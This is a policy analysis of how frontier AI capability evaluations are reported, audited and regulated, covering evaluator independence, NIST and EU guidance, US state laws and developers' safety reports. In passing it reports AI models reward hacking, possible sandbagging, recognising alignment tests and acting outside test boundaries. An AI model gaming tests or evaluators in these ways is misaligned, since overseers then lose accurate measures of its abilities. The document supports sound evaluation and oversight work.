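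| Feature | What the card should include | Average score (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The auditors' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| What | The system, the purpose of the test, and what would make the findings out of date | 1.25 |
| How | The procedure and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | The kind of access, with or without safeguards, and the computing, time and funding | 0.35 |
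| Integrity | How the developer or others chose the auditors, and who paid them | 0.15 |
| Review | Any independent review, contact details and a way to correct errors | 1.10 |

The reports were therefore weakest on the two features that matter most for judging independence. Only three of the 20 scored anything for integrity, and all three were developers' own papers. All seven reports from outside evaluators (Apollo Research, METR and government institutes) scored 0. Some of these organisations may have disclosed their funding elsewhere, but someone reading only the report would not have known.

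As with STREAM, auditors can get full marks for admitting a weakness, for example by saying that nobody reviewed their work and explaining why. Scores also varied within companies. Google DeepMind's four documents had average scores ranging from 0.56 to 1.44 across the principles and features, so its reporting seems to have depended a good deal on who wrote each document.

The advice on when findings go out of date is particularly useful for outside evaluators, who may not know what happens to a model after they return it. Staufer and colleagues give substantial fine-tuning as an example of a change that could make a result out of date. If Corvane tested release candidate 3 and Halden then retrained it, Corvane should state in its report that the findings may not apply to the released model.

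### AEF-1

The nonprofit Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of third-party evaluators. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the Forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent evaluations, on 4 December 2025. The standard's full title begins "Minimum Operating Conditions".

Section 2.2 of AEF-1 covers control by the developer, which it calls the system provider: "The system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." Section 2.4 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest clearly, including any stake that a competitor of the developer holds in them (2.4(3)) and whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor (2.4(5)). The standard also covers access and resources, freedom of analysis, the description of methods and results, and the protection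 of sensitive information.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) names Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adopters of AEF-1. It is an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies, and more than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They did not sign AEF-1 itself, which the letter offers as one example of suitable terms. The letter also says that far more work is necessary.

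*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes gaps in the conflict-of-interest rules. The employment question covers only people who work for the evaluator and the developer at the same time, so it misses someone who left the developer last month or is discussing a job there. The journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. One evaluator on METR's Anthropic assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet METR could answer "No" to the employment question. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this, so METR seems to have told readers about the talks even though the question did not require it. The checklist in another METR report, on OpenAI, did not show that a contributor had recently worked there.

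Bak-Coleman also points out that section 2.2 does not expressly stop a competitor from controlling the evaluator. The AI company Goodfire is to assess OpenAI's work from the inside. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, though there is no public evidence that it controls the company. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake but would not rule out the assessment. Two American heart associations are stricter with the experts who write their medical guidelines. An expert with ties to the maker of a competing product may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

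Some of these gaps are less serious than they look. The general duty in section 2.4 seems broad enough to cover job talks and recent employment, so the main problem is that the checklist omits them. The Forum could fix that by adding two questions. An evaluator's hope of being invited back would be harder to address. Corvane might soften its findings to keep Halden's goodwill even if it disclosed everything and Halden paid it nothing. The open letter calls for protection against retaliation and for funding that continues after an unflattering report, which would help more than another disclosure question.

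### How SecureBio applies the standard

SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, has published the practices it follows for every assessment. It asks for versions of a model without safety filters or safety training, reports which versions it received for each test, and says publicly if its access was too limited. Its reports on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both contain results that readers could easily misread if they didn't know which version SecureBio tested or how many questions a model refused.

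SecureBio accepts money from companies to cover the costs of some assessments but not all. It discloses which assessments were paid for and never accepts payment that depends on the results. It chooses its own methods and writes its own public reports. Developers see a draft so they can point out confidential business information, but they have no authority to remove unfavourable findings, even by claiming that a high score is confidential. If SecureBio redacts anything, it says whether the missing material affects its conclusions.

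The organisation also goes beyond AEF-1. It keeps a set of questions that it shares with nobody and regularly compares models' scores on these with their scores on its other questions, since a gap could mean that the others have leaked. It also puts canary strings, which are unusual, easily searchable pieces of text, into its tests to help detect leaks. It gives developers only summary scores so that they cannot train a model to do better on particular questions. It publishes corrections and intends to keep a time-stamped log of changes to its principles.

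SecureBio publishes its own report only where it judges public disclosure appropriate, so outsiders can't tell whether an assessment is missing from the public record. Some biology results are too dangerous to publish, but SecureBio could still list every assessment it has carried out, with the dates and the developer's name.

### What OpenAI asks evaluators to report

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) gives a developer's view and is mostly about whether a score means what it appears to mean. OpenAI wants reports to begin with the claim the test is meant to support. A test might estimate the most a model can do, compare several models under equal conditions, or measure how well safeguards resist attack. Testers estimating the most a model can do should use the strongest credible setup, while those comparing models should use shared conditions,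 even if these hold some models back. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government, adds that evaluators should say what kind of use the test represents, since a typical user and a malicious one may get very different results.

Reports should describe the tasks, the system tested, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks on validity. The system includes the harness, tools, reasoning settings and safeguards. The budget includes tokens, the small units of text a model processes. In a hacking test by the UK institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI says a result like this should count as a lower bound on the model's ability.

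The validity checks cover five problems:

- reward hacking, where a model gets credit through a shortcut
- refusals
- contamination, where the model has seen the answers or can look them up
- broken tasks
- sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly

Counting reward hacking as success can change a result substantially. In METR's test of GPT-5.4, the model's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 when METR stopped counting successes that came from reward hacking. Sandbagging is harder to rule out. Apollo told GPT-5.5 that high scores might block its release, and the model still answered correctly. But in 52% of the samples, its reasoning showed signs that it suspected an alignment test, so its good behaviour is limited evidence of what it would do elsewhere.

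The table compares these requests with AEF-1 and SecureBio's practice.

| What a reader needs to know | AEF-1 and SecureBio | OpenAI's playbook |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid | SecureBio discloses any funding and refuses payment that depends on results | Not covered |
| Ties to the developer | AEF-1 requires disclosure of conflicts of interest | Not covered |
| Who controlled the work | The developer may not control the evaluator, and SecureBio chooses its methods | Not covered, though OpenAI offers evaluators guidance on elicitation |
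| Access | SecureBio reports the versions and dates, and whether access was sufficient | The system tested, but not what the developer refused to provide |
| Who could edit the report | SecureBio limits redactions and says whether they affect its conclusions | Details are subject to security and confidentiality, with no rule on who decides |
| The claim under test | No separate item in SecureBio's list | Comparison, highest ability or strength of safeguards |
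| Tools and elicitation | Harness, tools and settings | The same, with an account of how well the setup supports the claim |
| Budget | The period of access | Turns, tokens, attempts, time and cost |
| Validity checks | SecureBio checks for leaked questions | All five problems, and how they affected the score |

A good report needs to satisfy both OpenAI's requests and SecureBio's list, because they address different kinds of error. An evaluator half-owned by OpenAI could still meet all of OpenAI's requests. An evaluator with no conflicts of interest could satisfy SecureBio's list and still publish a figure of 13 hours when the correct figure was 6 hours.

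OpenAI's playbook also has a gap in its technical advice, because it leaves misalignment and other propensity claims for later work. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers part of this gap, proposing that evaluators publicly confirm or refute developers' claims about models that might secretly work against them. It also notes that some companies have since published principles for third-party assessments, so the playbook should not be taken as the industry's final position on independence.

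OpenAI asks outside evaluators of its models' capabilities to include at least one baseline run with Codex, its own coding agent. This guards against weak elicitation but gives OpenAI some influence over the method. Evaluators should therefore say whether they followed the request and what other setups they tried.

Reports should mention accidents too. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had acted outside the intended test boundaries at the UK institute and the security company Irregular. It promised to review its approach to third-party testing but announced no new rules.

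Neither the playbook nor SecureBio's principles require evaluators to register a plan before they start. A plan would be especially useful for outside evaluations because it could record what the evaluator asked for as well as what it intended to do. If Corvane had registered its requests for a helpful-only version of H-4 and ten days of testing, readers could later see that it received neither. Halden would also find it harder to have an awkward test dropped from the report, since the plan would show that Corvane had meant to run it.

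## What do government guidelines and laws require?

No government appears to require AI testers to register a plan before they begin. Government institutes publish detailed advice on protocols and statistics, but nobody has to follow it. The laws mostly concern what a developer must publish or send to officials. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they are complying with a law.

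### NIST's draft guidance

On 30 January 2026, NIST released draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2, for public comment until 31 March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guidance is voluntary and meant for technical staff who test AI, whether they work for developers, customers or outside evaluators. NIST asked commenters which of the practices were established and which were still emerging.

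It still seems to be a draft. In July, an international network of government institutes published its own guidance and linked to the January version. No final version appears to have come out by early December.

The NIST draft covers the protocol, the analysis and the report, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which goes through it practice by practice. Under the draft, evaluators define their objectives, choose benchmarks to suit them, design a protocol, run the test and look for bugs. In the analysis, they consider both the randomness in a model's answers and the choice of questions, the two parts of the variance that Miller separates. NIST warns that the analysis may still miss the effects of prompt format. In the report, evaluators qualify their claims and consider giving results for individual questions as well as averages. NIST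 classes releasing transcripts, the full records of what a model did, as an emerging practice.

The Princeton researchers mainly object that the draft concentrates on accuracy and treats repeated runs as an optional way to reduce uncertainty. They ran 14 models five times on each task and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. They consider an agent that fails unpredictably worse for customers than one that always fails on the same tasks.

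In a test for dangerous capabilities, an unpredictable model is more worrying than a consistent one with the same average score. Suppose one model always solves the same 56% of problems, and another has a 56% chance of solving each problem. Both score about 56% on a single run. With five independent attempts at each problem, the first still solves 56%, but the second solves about 98% (1 − 0.44^5) at least once. Someone who could recognise a correct answer would get far more help from the second model.

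NIST's AI centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its findings on how safely particular AI systems perform, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. The centre has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after President Trump's preferred term for AI. Its budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

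In August, NIST (2026) released a draft framework for building custom evaluations, NIST AI 200-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) followed on 24 November, with comments open until 22 February. Halden, the invented developer, wrote its own LabFix questions and now has to run an uplift study, so these two drafts may be more useful to it than AI 800-2.

### The international network's first guidance

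The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first best-practice document in July 2026. It builds on NIST's draft and is also voluntary. The intended readers are outside evaluators who run existing, automatically graded tests, and the advice follows the order of their work:

1. Decide why the test is necessary, such as to compare models or to assess the risk of misuse in hacking.
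2. Define the ability to be measured, including what the definition leaves out, and measure its component skills separately.
3. Survey existing benchmarks. For each candidate, write down what it claims to measure, how well the evidence supports the claim, and whether it is too easy, too small or likely to have leaked.
4. Design the protocol, which covers the choice of items, the format of the prompts, the way of querying the model and the scoring.
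5. Tune the prompts and settings on separate items, and log each change.
6. Start with small runs to catch bugs, then run the full test and keep complete logs.

Evaluators should score every model the same way but may vary the prompts, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. They should also record which company's servers ran the model, since the same model can have different capabilities on different services. Before the main run, they should compare early results with published scores, in case they have received a degraded version.

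The record of changes would answer many questions about elicitation because it includes the settings that testers tried and discarded. A reader could see, for example, whether Halden tried 30 prompts or 200. The Network also wants testers to label each log as belonging to a debugging run, a development run or the final test. If testers labeled the logs honestly, an outsider could tell whether they ran the final test only once. But testers keep these records themselves, and nothing requires them to show the logs to anyone.

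The glossary describes pre-registration as best practice, but the steps do not include it. The glossary also uses the term only in the looser sense, which does not require a time stamp from an outside party.

The document doesn't cover agents, red-teaming, propensity tests, uplift studies, assessments that depend on specialists, building new tests, or interpreting results. Halden could use it to run LabFix properly, but it wouldn't help Halden write the questions, choose a threshold of 60%, or decide what to do about a score of 56%. These are among the hardest parts of a release decision. The Network had good reason to begin with something simpler, since new evaluators will probably start with automated tests.

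The Network's rule of thumb for splitting the items also shows why turning such guidance into law too soon would be risky. If Halden had used 70% to 80% of its 250 questions for tuning, it would have scored H-4 on only 50 to 75 of them, and the margin of error would have been 11 to 14 points instead of 7. The caveat about absolute numbers is in a footnote, and a regulator could easily leave it out of a checklist.

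### What to share and what to do first

Members of the Network have published separate posts on questions that the document leaves open. According to the Canadian post on reporting, from ISED, evaluators should state at least the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limitations, and any conflicts of interest. Almost every evaluation should also include a confidence interval. In the post's example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has an interval of 74% to 89%, which matches the Wilson formula. A second model with 87 correct answers may therefore be no better.

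That conclusion is right for this example. Even if the second model correctly answered every question the first did, plus four more, chance alone would produce a result this one-sided about one time in eight. On larger tests, however, two intervals can overlap even when one model is clearly better, so the question-by-question comparison that Miller recommends is safer.

ISED suggests different reports for different readers. The public would get enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as government institutes would get sensitive details, and the developer would get a full account of any weaknesses. ISED also says evaluators who can't publish their questions should explain how they wrote and checked them, perhaps with made-up examples. The post links to a reporting template from the US centre and recommends keeping templates flexible, because rigid ones could encourage gaming.

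UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice from the French institute, INESIA, on testing with limited time and money. INESIA recommends that evaluators first identify which decision the test will inform and which results would change the next step. They should then start with light testing and go deeper if there are signs of something worth investigating.

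The first half of this advice would improve almost any protocol, because a test whose result cannot change anything wastes money. The second half needs care when the aim is to rule out a danger, since a light test may miss the danger if its elicitation is weak. It would be safer to use light tests only to decide which dangers to examine first. The Network plans to work on agents next.

### The EU's law and its code of practice

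Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which is binding, obliges companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". But Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) found that no standards yet existed to promote the quality of such evaluations. They proposed judging evaluations on internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability (roughly, how easily other people can run the test elsewhere).

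The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by independent experts, fills part of the gap. Its Safety and Security chapter offers companies a way to comply with Article 55. Appendix 3 of that chapter requires evaluations to have "internal validity", "external validity" and "reproducibility", three of the four qualities in the earlier proposal.

The 56% on LabFix would be internally valid if it accurately measured H-4's performance on the test and did not come from a faulty answer key or leaked questions. It would be externally valid if it were a good guide to how much H-4 would help a beginner in a laboratory. It would be reproducible if another team with the same model, questions and settings got much the same result. Halden could probably show internal validity and reproducibility, but external validity depends on its assumption that beginners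 fail mostly at the bench.

These requirements describe a good test but not how to run one. The Code doesn't set a number of questions or a statistical method, and it doesn't make developers register their analysis. It does require them to define levels of risk in a safety framework, largely in terms of model capabilities, and to explain which levels they would accept. Developers therefore have to commit to some kind of threshold in advance, but they can still decide later how to count refusals.

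When eliciting a model's capabilities, developers must match the efforts of likely attackers and try to prevent the model from deceiving the testers, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary of Appendix 3.2. Appendix 3.5 also requires independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar in safety to one that has already been through the process or the developer has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The second exemption is understandable while such evaluators are scarce, but regulators will need to check how hard the developer looked.

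### What goes into an EU model report

Under the European Commission's Code, a developer sends a model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report describes the model and explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable, what margin for error it allowed, and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. The last item resembles the STREAM criterion on what would have changed the developer's conclusion.

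The report also contains all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk and describes the tasks, scoring, elicitation and any comparison with people or earlier models. For each relevant evaluation, the developer includes at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can request more. The developer must state what access and resources its own testers and the outside evaluators had. It also attaches any reports by outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows.

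For H-4, this would give officials the scoring rule and five random answers as well as a score. Five answers would be too few to estimate how often the model refused, since a sample of that size has about a 53% chance of containing none of the 24 refusals. But officials could ask for the other 195 answers and calculate both the 56% and 64% scores themselves.

The AI Office should receive the report by the time the model goes on sale, without redactions unless national security law requires them. A developer acting in good faith can send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later, so the model may already be in use when officials see the detailed results. Developers must keep reports up to date, which usually means updating them at least every six months for their most capable models.

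The public sees much less than the AI Office. A developer publishes a summary of its model report only if, and to the extent that, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it can remove sensitive commercial information. Since the AI Office sees the full report, it would be well placed to provide the kind of attestation that McCaslin and colleagues suggest, but the Code does not require it to.

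### Signing and enforcement

Signatories of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one relevant to dangerous capability tests. Meta declined to sign in July 2025. Companies that do not sign must still comply with the AI Act and demonstrate their compliance in another way.

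The obligations took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Its powers include demanding information, obtaining access to a model and ordering a recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under the Act, it can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

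These powers give the vague language of Appendix 3 some force, because officials can ask a developer to justify its methods. Their effect depends on what the AI Office accepts as rigorous. If it approved a report based on one plain prompt and 48 questions, other developers would have little reason to do better.

### A White House accord

The US has no federal law of this kind. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of several AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI's parent company, signed a voluntary accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that companies will set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check whether the controls work, and have a board committee review the findings.

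Trump called the accord "morally binding". ABC News reported that, by early November, his administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. An auditor could help enforce a good protocol at a company that already had one, but the reported terms include nothing about what a test should look like.

### Three state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, but most of its safety duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a safety framework explaining how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, use outside evaluators, and take account of national and international standards.

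The company must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. The report summarizes the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The company sends the state separate summaries of risks from its internal use of models. It may redact trade secrets and information whose publication would endanger security, but must describe the nature of the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

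The word "summaries" leaves Halden a lot of freedom. Halden could write that H-4 scored 56% on LabFix, below its threshold, and leave out the 24 refusals and the margin of error. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but this statement would be hard to prove misleading because every number in it is correct.

SB 53 does more for protocols indirectly, by requiring a company to follow its own published framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If Halden promised in its framework to follow NIST AI 800-2, or to file a plan with a third party before every biology test, the state could enforce that promise. But a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

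New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual limit of 15 days. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have made developers record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure, which was the closest any of the three states came to requiring a written protocol. Later amendments made the law more like California's and appear to have removed this clause.

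Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028. How much they reveal about testing will depend partly on what developers have promised. An auditor can check whether Halden ran LabFix as it promised in its framework, but if Halden promised only that it "evaluates biological risk", almost any test would satisfy that.

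None of the three laws appears to prescribe a test protocol, a statistical method or a standard report format. The table compares them with the guidance and the EU's Code.

| Instrument | Advance specification | Uncertainty | Elicitation details | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 (voluntary draft) | Objectives and protocol before the main run | Yes | Yes, as protocol settings | Recommended |
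| The Network's document (voluntary) | Objectives and protocol; the glossary recommends pre-registration | Yes | Yes, with a record of every change | Objectives and uncertainty in the report; no duty to publish the logs |
| ISED's post (voluntary) | No | Yes, nearly always with a confidence interval | Model settings and prompts | Yes, except for hazardous details and some test questions |
| EU Code (voluntary route to complying with a binding law) | Risk levels, but not the analysis | No set method, though internal validity implies some account of it | Yes, in the report to the AI Office | A summary, where necessary |
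| California SB 53 (binding since January 2026) | Approach to thresholds, in the framework | Not specified | Not specified | Framework and summaries of results |
| New York RAISE Act (binding from January 2027) | General approach, in the framework | Not specified | Not specified | Framework |
| Illinois SB 315 (binding from January 2027, audits from 2028) | General approach, in the framework | Not specified | Not specified | Framework |

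## How far have frontier developers adopted these standards?

Since no law prescribes a test protocol or a report format, developers mostly decide how much to disclose. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI now publish long safety reports that contain some of what STREAM asks for. There is much less evidence that they plan their tests as PREP-Eval recommends, and hardly any that they register the plans.

"Adoption" can mean several things. Halden, the invented developer, could endorse STREAM in a blog post but never use it, or cite it in its report on H-4 but leave out half the items. It could follow many of the items without having heard of the standard, because any careful tester says how many questions a test has. Outsiders could also score its report, whether or not Halden wanted them to. The most detailed evidence comes from outside scoring of reports that developers wrote before STREAM existed.

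### Three reports from spring 2025

Reed and colleagues scored OpenAI's report on o3 (16 April 2025), Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 (22 May) and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro (27 June). They considered only companies that had promised to test for chemical and biological risks. The three reports were among the most detailed available. Some other developers had published no report on their flagship model, or too little to compare, so the industry as a whole would probably have scored lower.

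STREAM came out in August 2025, after all three reports, so the scores are a baseline and cannot show whether the standard changed anyone's behaviour. Because time was short, one analyst instead of the usual two made the first pass through the Gemini report, though all three authors then discussed it.

Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met in at least one report, including eight that at least one report fully met. No report met the other seven. But the count of 16 is based on the best example of each practice from any company, and individual tests did much worse.

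| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Open-ended questions about laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI o3 | Long-form questions about biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | A subset of LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark (the report's highest count) | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology questions, and a proxy test for knowledge of weapons (the report's highest count) | 5 of 19 |

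Two of the totals, 20 and 23, may have been swapped. STREAM's grading criteria don't apply to multiple-choice tests, so at most 20 criteria should apply to LAB-Bench, and up to 23 to OpenAI's open-ended test. If the totals were swapped, OpenAI's result would be 48% instead of 55%, and Anthropic's would be 55% instead of 48%. Google would still be well behind both, so the conclusion would hardly change, but the possible error is another reason not to rank companies on small differences.

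The companies left out different details. For example, all three used some version of SecureBio's virology test, but Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals and no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores and no labelled intervals. Each could have filled its gap by doing what a competitor had done. Some omissions would take only minutes to fix, since a benchmark's own paper usually gives the number of questions and the experts' results.

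Gemini 2.5 Pro's results were hard to interpret without human scores. Google DeepMind compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was good enough to worry about. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, the model was ahead on three of six tests, and the difference was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. A note under the chart acknowledges that one of these comparisons is unfair to the experts, who took a harder version of the virology test. They had to find all the correct answers, while the model had to choose only one.

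The seven criteria that no report met include printing an example question from a benchmark, describing elicitation in full, and giving concrete conditions under which the developer would have reached a different conclusion. Companies may have withheld example questions and elicitation details for fear of helping attackers or competitors, although STREAM allows redactions and attestations for such cases.

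The missing conditions are harder to excuse because two of the companies already had part of what they needed. OpenAI used "indicative thresholds" internally. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark but did not directly state how the results would combine into a higher or lower rating. If a model crosses two of five thresholds, for example, readers need to know what the company would have concluded if the model had crossed four.

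### A tie at 59%

The virology test in OpenAI's o3 report shows how much a missing detail can matter. OpenAI's o3 and o1 tied at 59% when each chose one answer per question, but o3 led 44% to 35% when SecureBio asked for all the correct answers.

The harder format can show an improvement that the easier one misses. Suppose each question has five statements and a model judges each one separately. A model that judges 85% of statements correctly will get all five right on 0.85^5 = 44% of questions, while one that judges 81% correctly will do so on 0.81^5 = 35%. A 4-point difference in judging statements becomes a 9-point difference in the score. If the model has to pick only one answer, it can choose the one it rates most likely to be correct, and it gets no credit for judging the others better.

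Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have reached its ceiling, though 59% would be a low ceiling. Chance could also explain much of the contrast. If both versions had 322 questions, the number in the final test, the 95% interval for the difference between two separate scores near 59% would be about ±7.6 points, so the tie is compatible with a real gain of up to 7.6 points. On the harder version, the gain is 9 points, with an interval from about 1.5 to 16.5. A real gain of five points on both versions would fit both results. Comparing the models question by question would probably narrow these intervals. The early version also had a slightly different set of questions, so the format was not the only difference.

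SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report, so OpenAI can't fairly be blamed for departing from it. OpenAI did report that the models chose a single answer, and it clearly explained how it had changed another benchmark, ProtocolQA, from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. For the virology test, however, it gave no margin of error and didn't warn that the easier format might not distinguish between the two models. Had the report included the margin of error, nearly eight points, few readers would have taken the two scores of 59% as proof that nothing had changed.

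### The reports of autumn 2026

Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, and they asked others to repeat the exercise on newer models. This section compares the latest reports from the same three companies on five items: sample sizes, uncertainty, elicitation, the conditions that would overturn the conclusion, and pre-registration. The comparison is based on an informal reading of summaries, headings and public score tables, and is not a STREAM score. A heading shows only that a company wrote something on the subject.

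The pages that most people read may omit sample sizes and margins of error. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists scores on 14 benchmarks without question counts or margins of error, and refers readers to the system card for the methods. On a test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards. The gap could come from the safeguards or from chance, and readers can't tell which from the table.

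The same table lists Mythos 5.2's score of 76.3% on a hacking benchmark beside 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber. According to a footnote, each company's scores come from different tasks, so the comparison means little. To its credit, Anthropic states whether safeguards were on and how much effort each model used. A product page serves a different purpose from a safety report, but probably has many more readers.

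Google now gives elicitation its own sections in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), with a general section of about a page and further sections under hacking and manipulation. Another section, on biological and other weapons, covers whether the model recognised the tests or deliberately did badly on them. This goes beyond the standard, because no question in STREAM's summary checklist covers it. Whether the elicitation sections would earn full credit depends on details such as the prompts, sampling settings and time limits.

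Anthropic has come closer to stating what would overturn its conclusions. In September it judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 fell short of its CB-2 threshold, which a model reaches when it can functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reaches the same conclusion about that model, partly because it had not improved on several weaknesses that the company considered "disqualifying" in Mythos 5.1.

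This implies a condition, since a model without those weaknesses would presumably need a different verdict. To make the condition complete, Anthropic would also have to specify before testing how many of the weaknesses a model must overcome. The comparison with Mythos 5.1 also risks missing a gradual rise if each new model differs "only modestly" from the last, a risk that McCaslin and colleagues described.

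Developers can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Announcing such a change is much better than making it silently, and Anthropic announced this one before the September verdicts. But the dates of the documents do not show whether Anthropic's testers had already seen results for the models they later judged. A time-stamped plan that stated when testing began could settle that.

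OpenAI groups its tests by the decision they inform. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has one section for tests of "High" biological capabilities, another for tests of "Critical" ones, and a third for "additional informational assessments". The company rated both of its new models, Astra and Sol, High for biology and chemistry and Critical for hacking, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The arrangement resembles the division between confirmatory and exploratory tests, but it serves the same purpose only if OpenAI sorted the tests before it saw the results. Otherwise, a tester could move an alarming result to the informational section.

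The best evidence on pre-registration is still Reuel and colleagues' collection of published results, where the field for it was empty in June 2026. Some developers may have filed plans privately, but mentioning a public registration would take only a link and a date.

OpenAI keeps a dated log of changes made to its GPT-6 Astra report after publication. On 22 September 2026, it recorded that it had corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a test about health, because of a misconfiguration. It also recorded that it had updated some alignment tests and put the new results in an appendix. A registered plan needs the same kind of record for its amendments, starting before the tests are run.

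These documents now regularly cover outside testing. Google's report has sections on independent testing for weapons, hacking and manipulation. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's commentary on Anthropic's system card, discusses a section with METR's report on Mythos 5.2's capabilities.

The documents have also become very long, with Google's at more than 90 pages. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says the commentary skips, where possible, the many parts of OpenAI's card that look as expected. If a regular reviewer of these reports has to skip parts of them, a standard order and a one-page summary of the key details would probably help more than another 20 pages.

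Chinese developers have a thinner record. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) lists no chemical or biological tests for DeepSeek R1, a model with freely downloadable weights, and more than ten for Claude Opus 4. The DeepSeek entry is well over a year old and doesn't show what the company does now. The gap matters more for models with downloadable weights because a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

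### What companies promise in advance

Model reports describe tests that have already happened. A safety framework sets out in advance how a company will assess and limit severe risks, so it is the closest thing most developers have to a public protocol. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by researchers at SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries.

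As of December 2025, Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best provision any company had written for each criterion would have scored 54%, so the companies could improve their frameworks a good deal by borrowing from one another, as they could with their model reports.

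Several of the criteria bear directly on testing:

| What the framework should contain | Scores |
|---|---|
| Elicitation that matches what likely attackers could do | OpenAI 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft 75%, five companies 0% |
| A schedule for repeating the tests | Anthropic 100%, Naver 90%, seven companies 10% or less |
| Capability thresholds with numbers | Eight companies 10% or less |
| Safeguard thresholds with numbers | Nobody above 10% |
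| Outside checks that security measures are sufficient | Anthropic and OpenAI highest, with 25% |
| Outside checks that safeguards against misuse are sufficient | OpenAI and G42 25%, Anthropic 10% |
| A promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | All twelve 0% |

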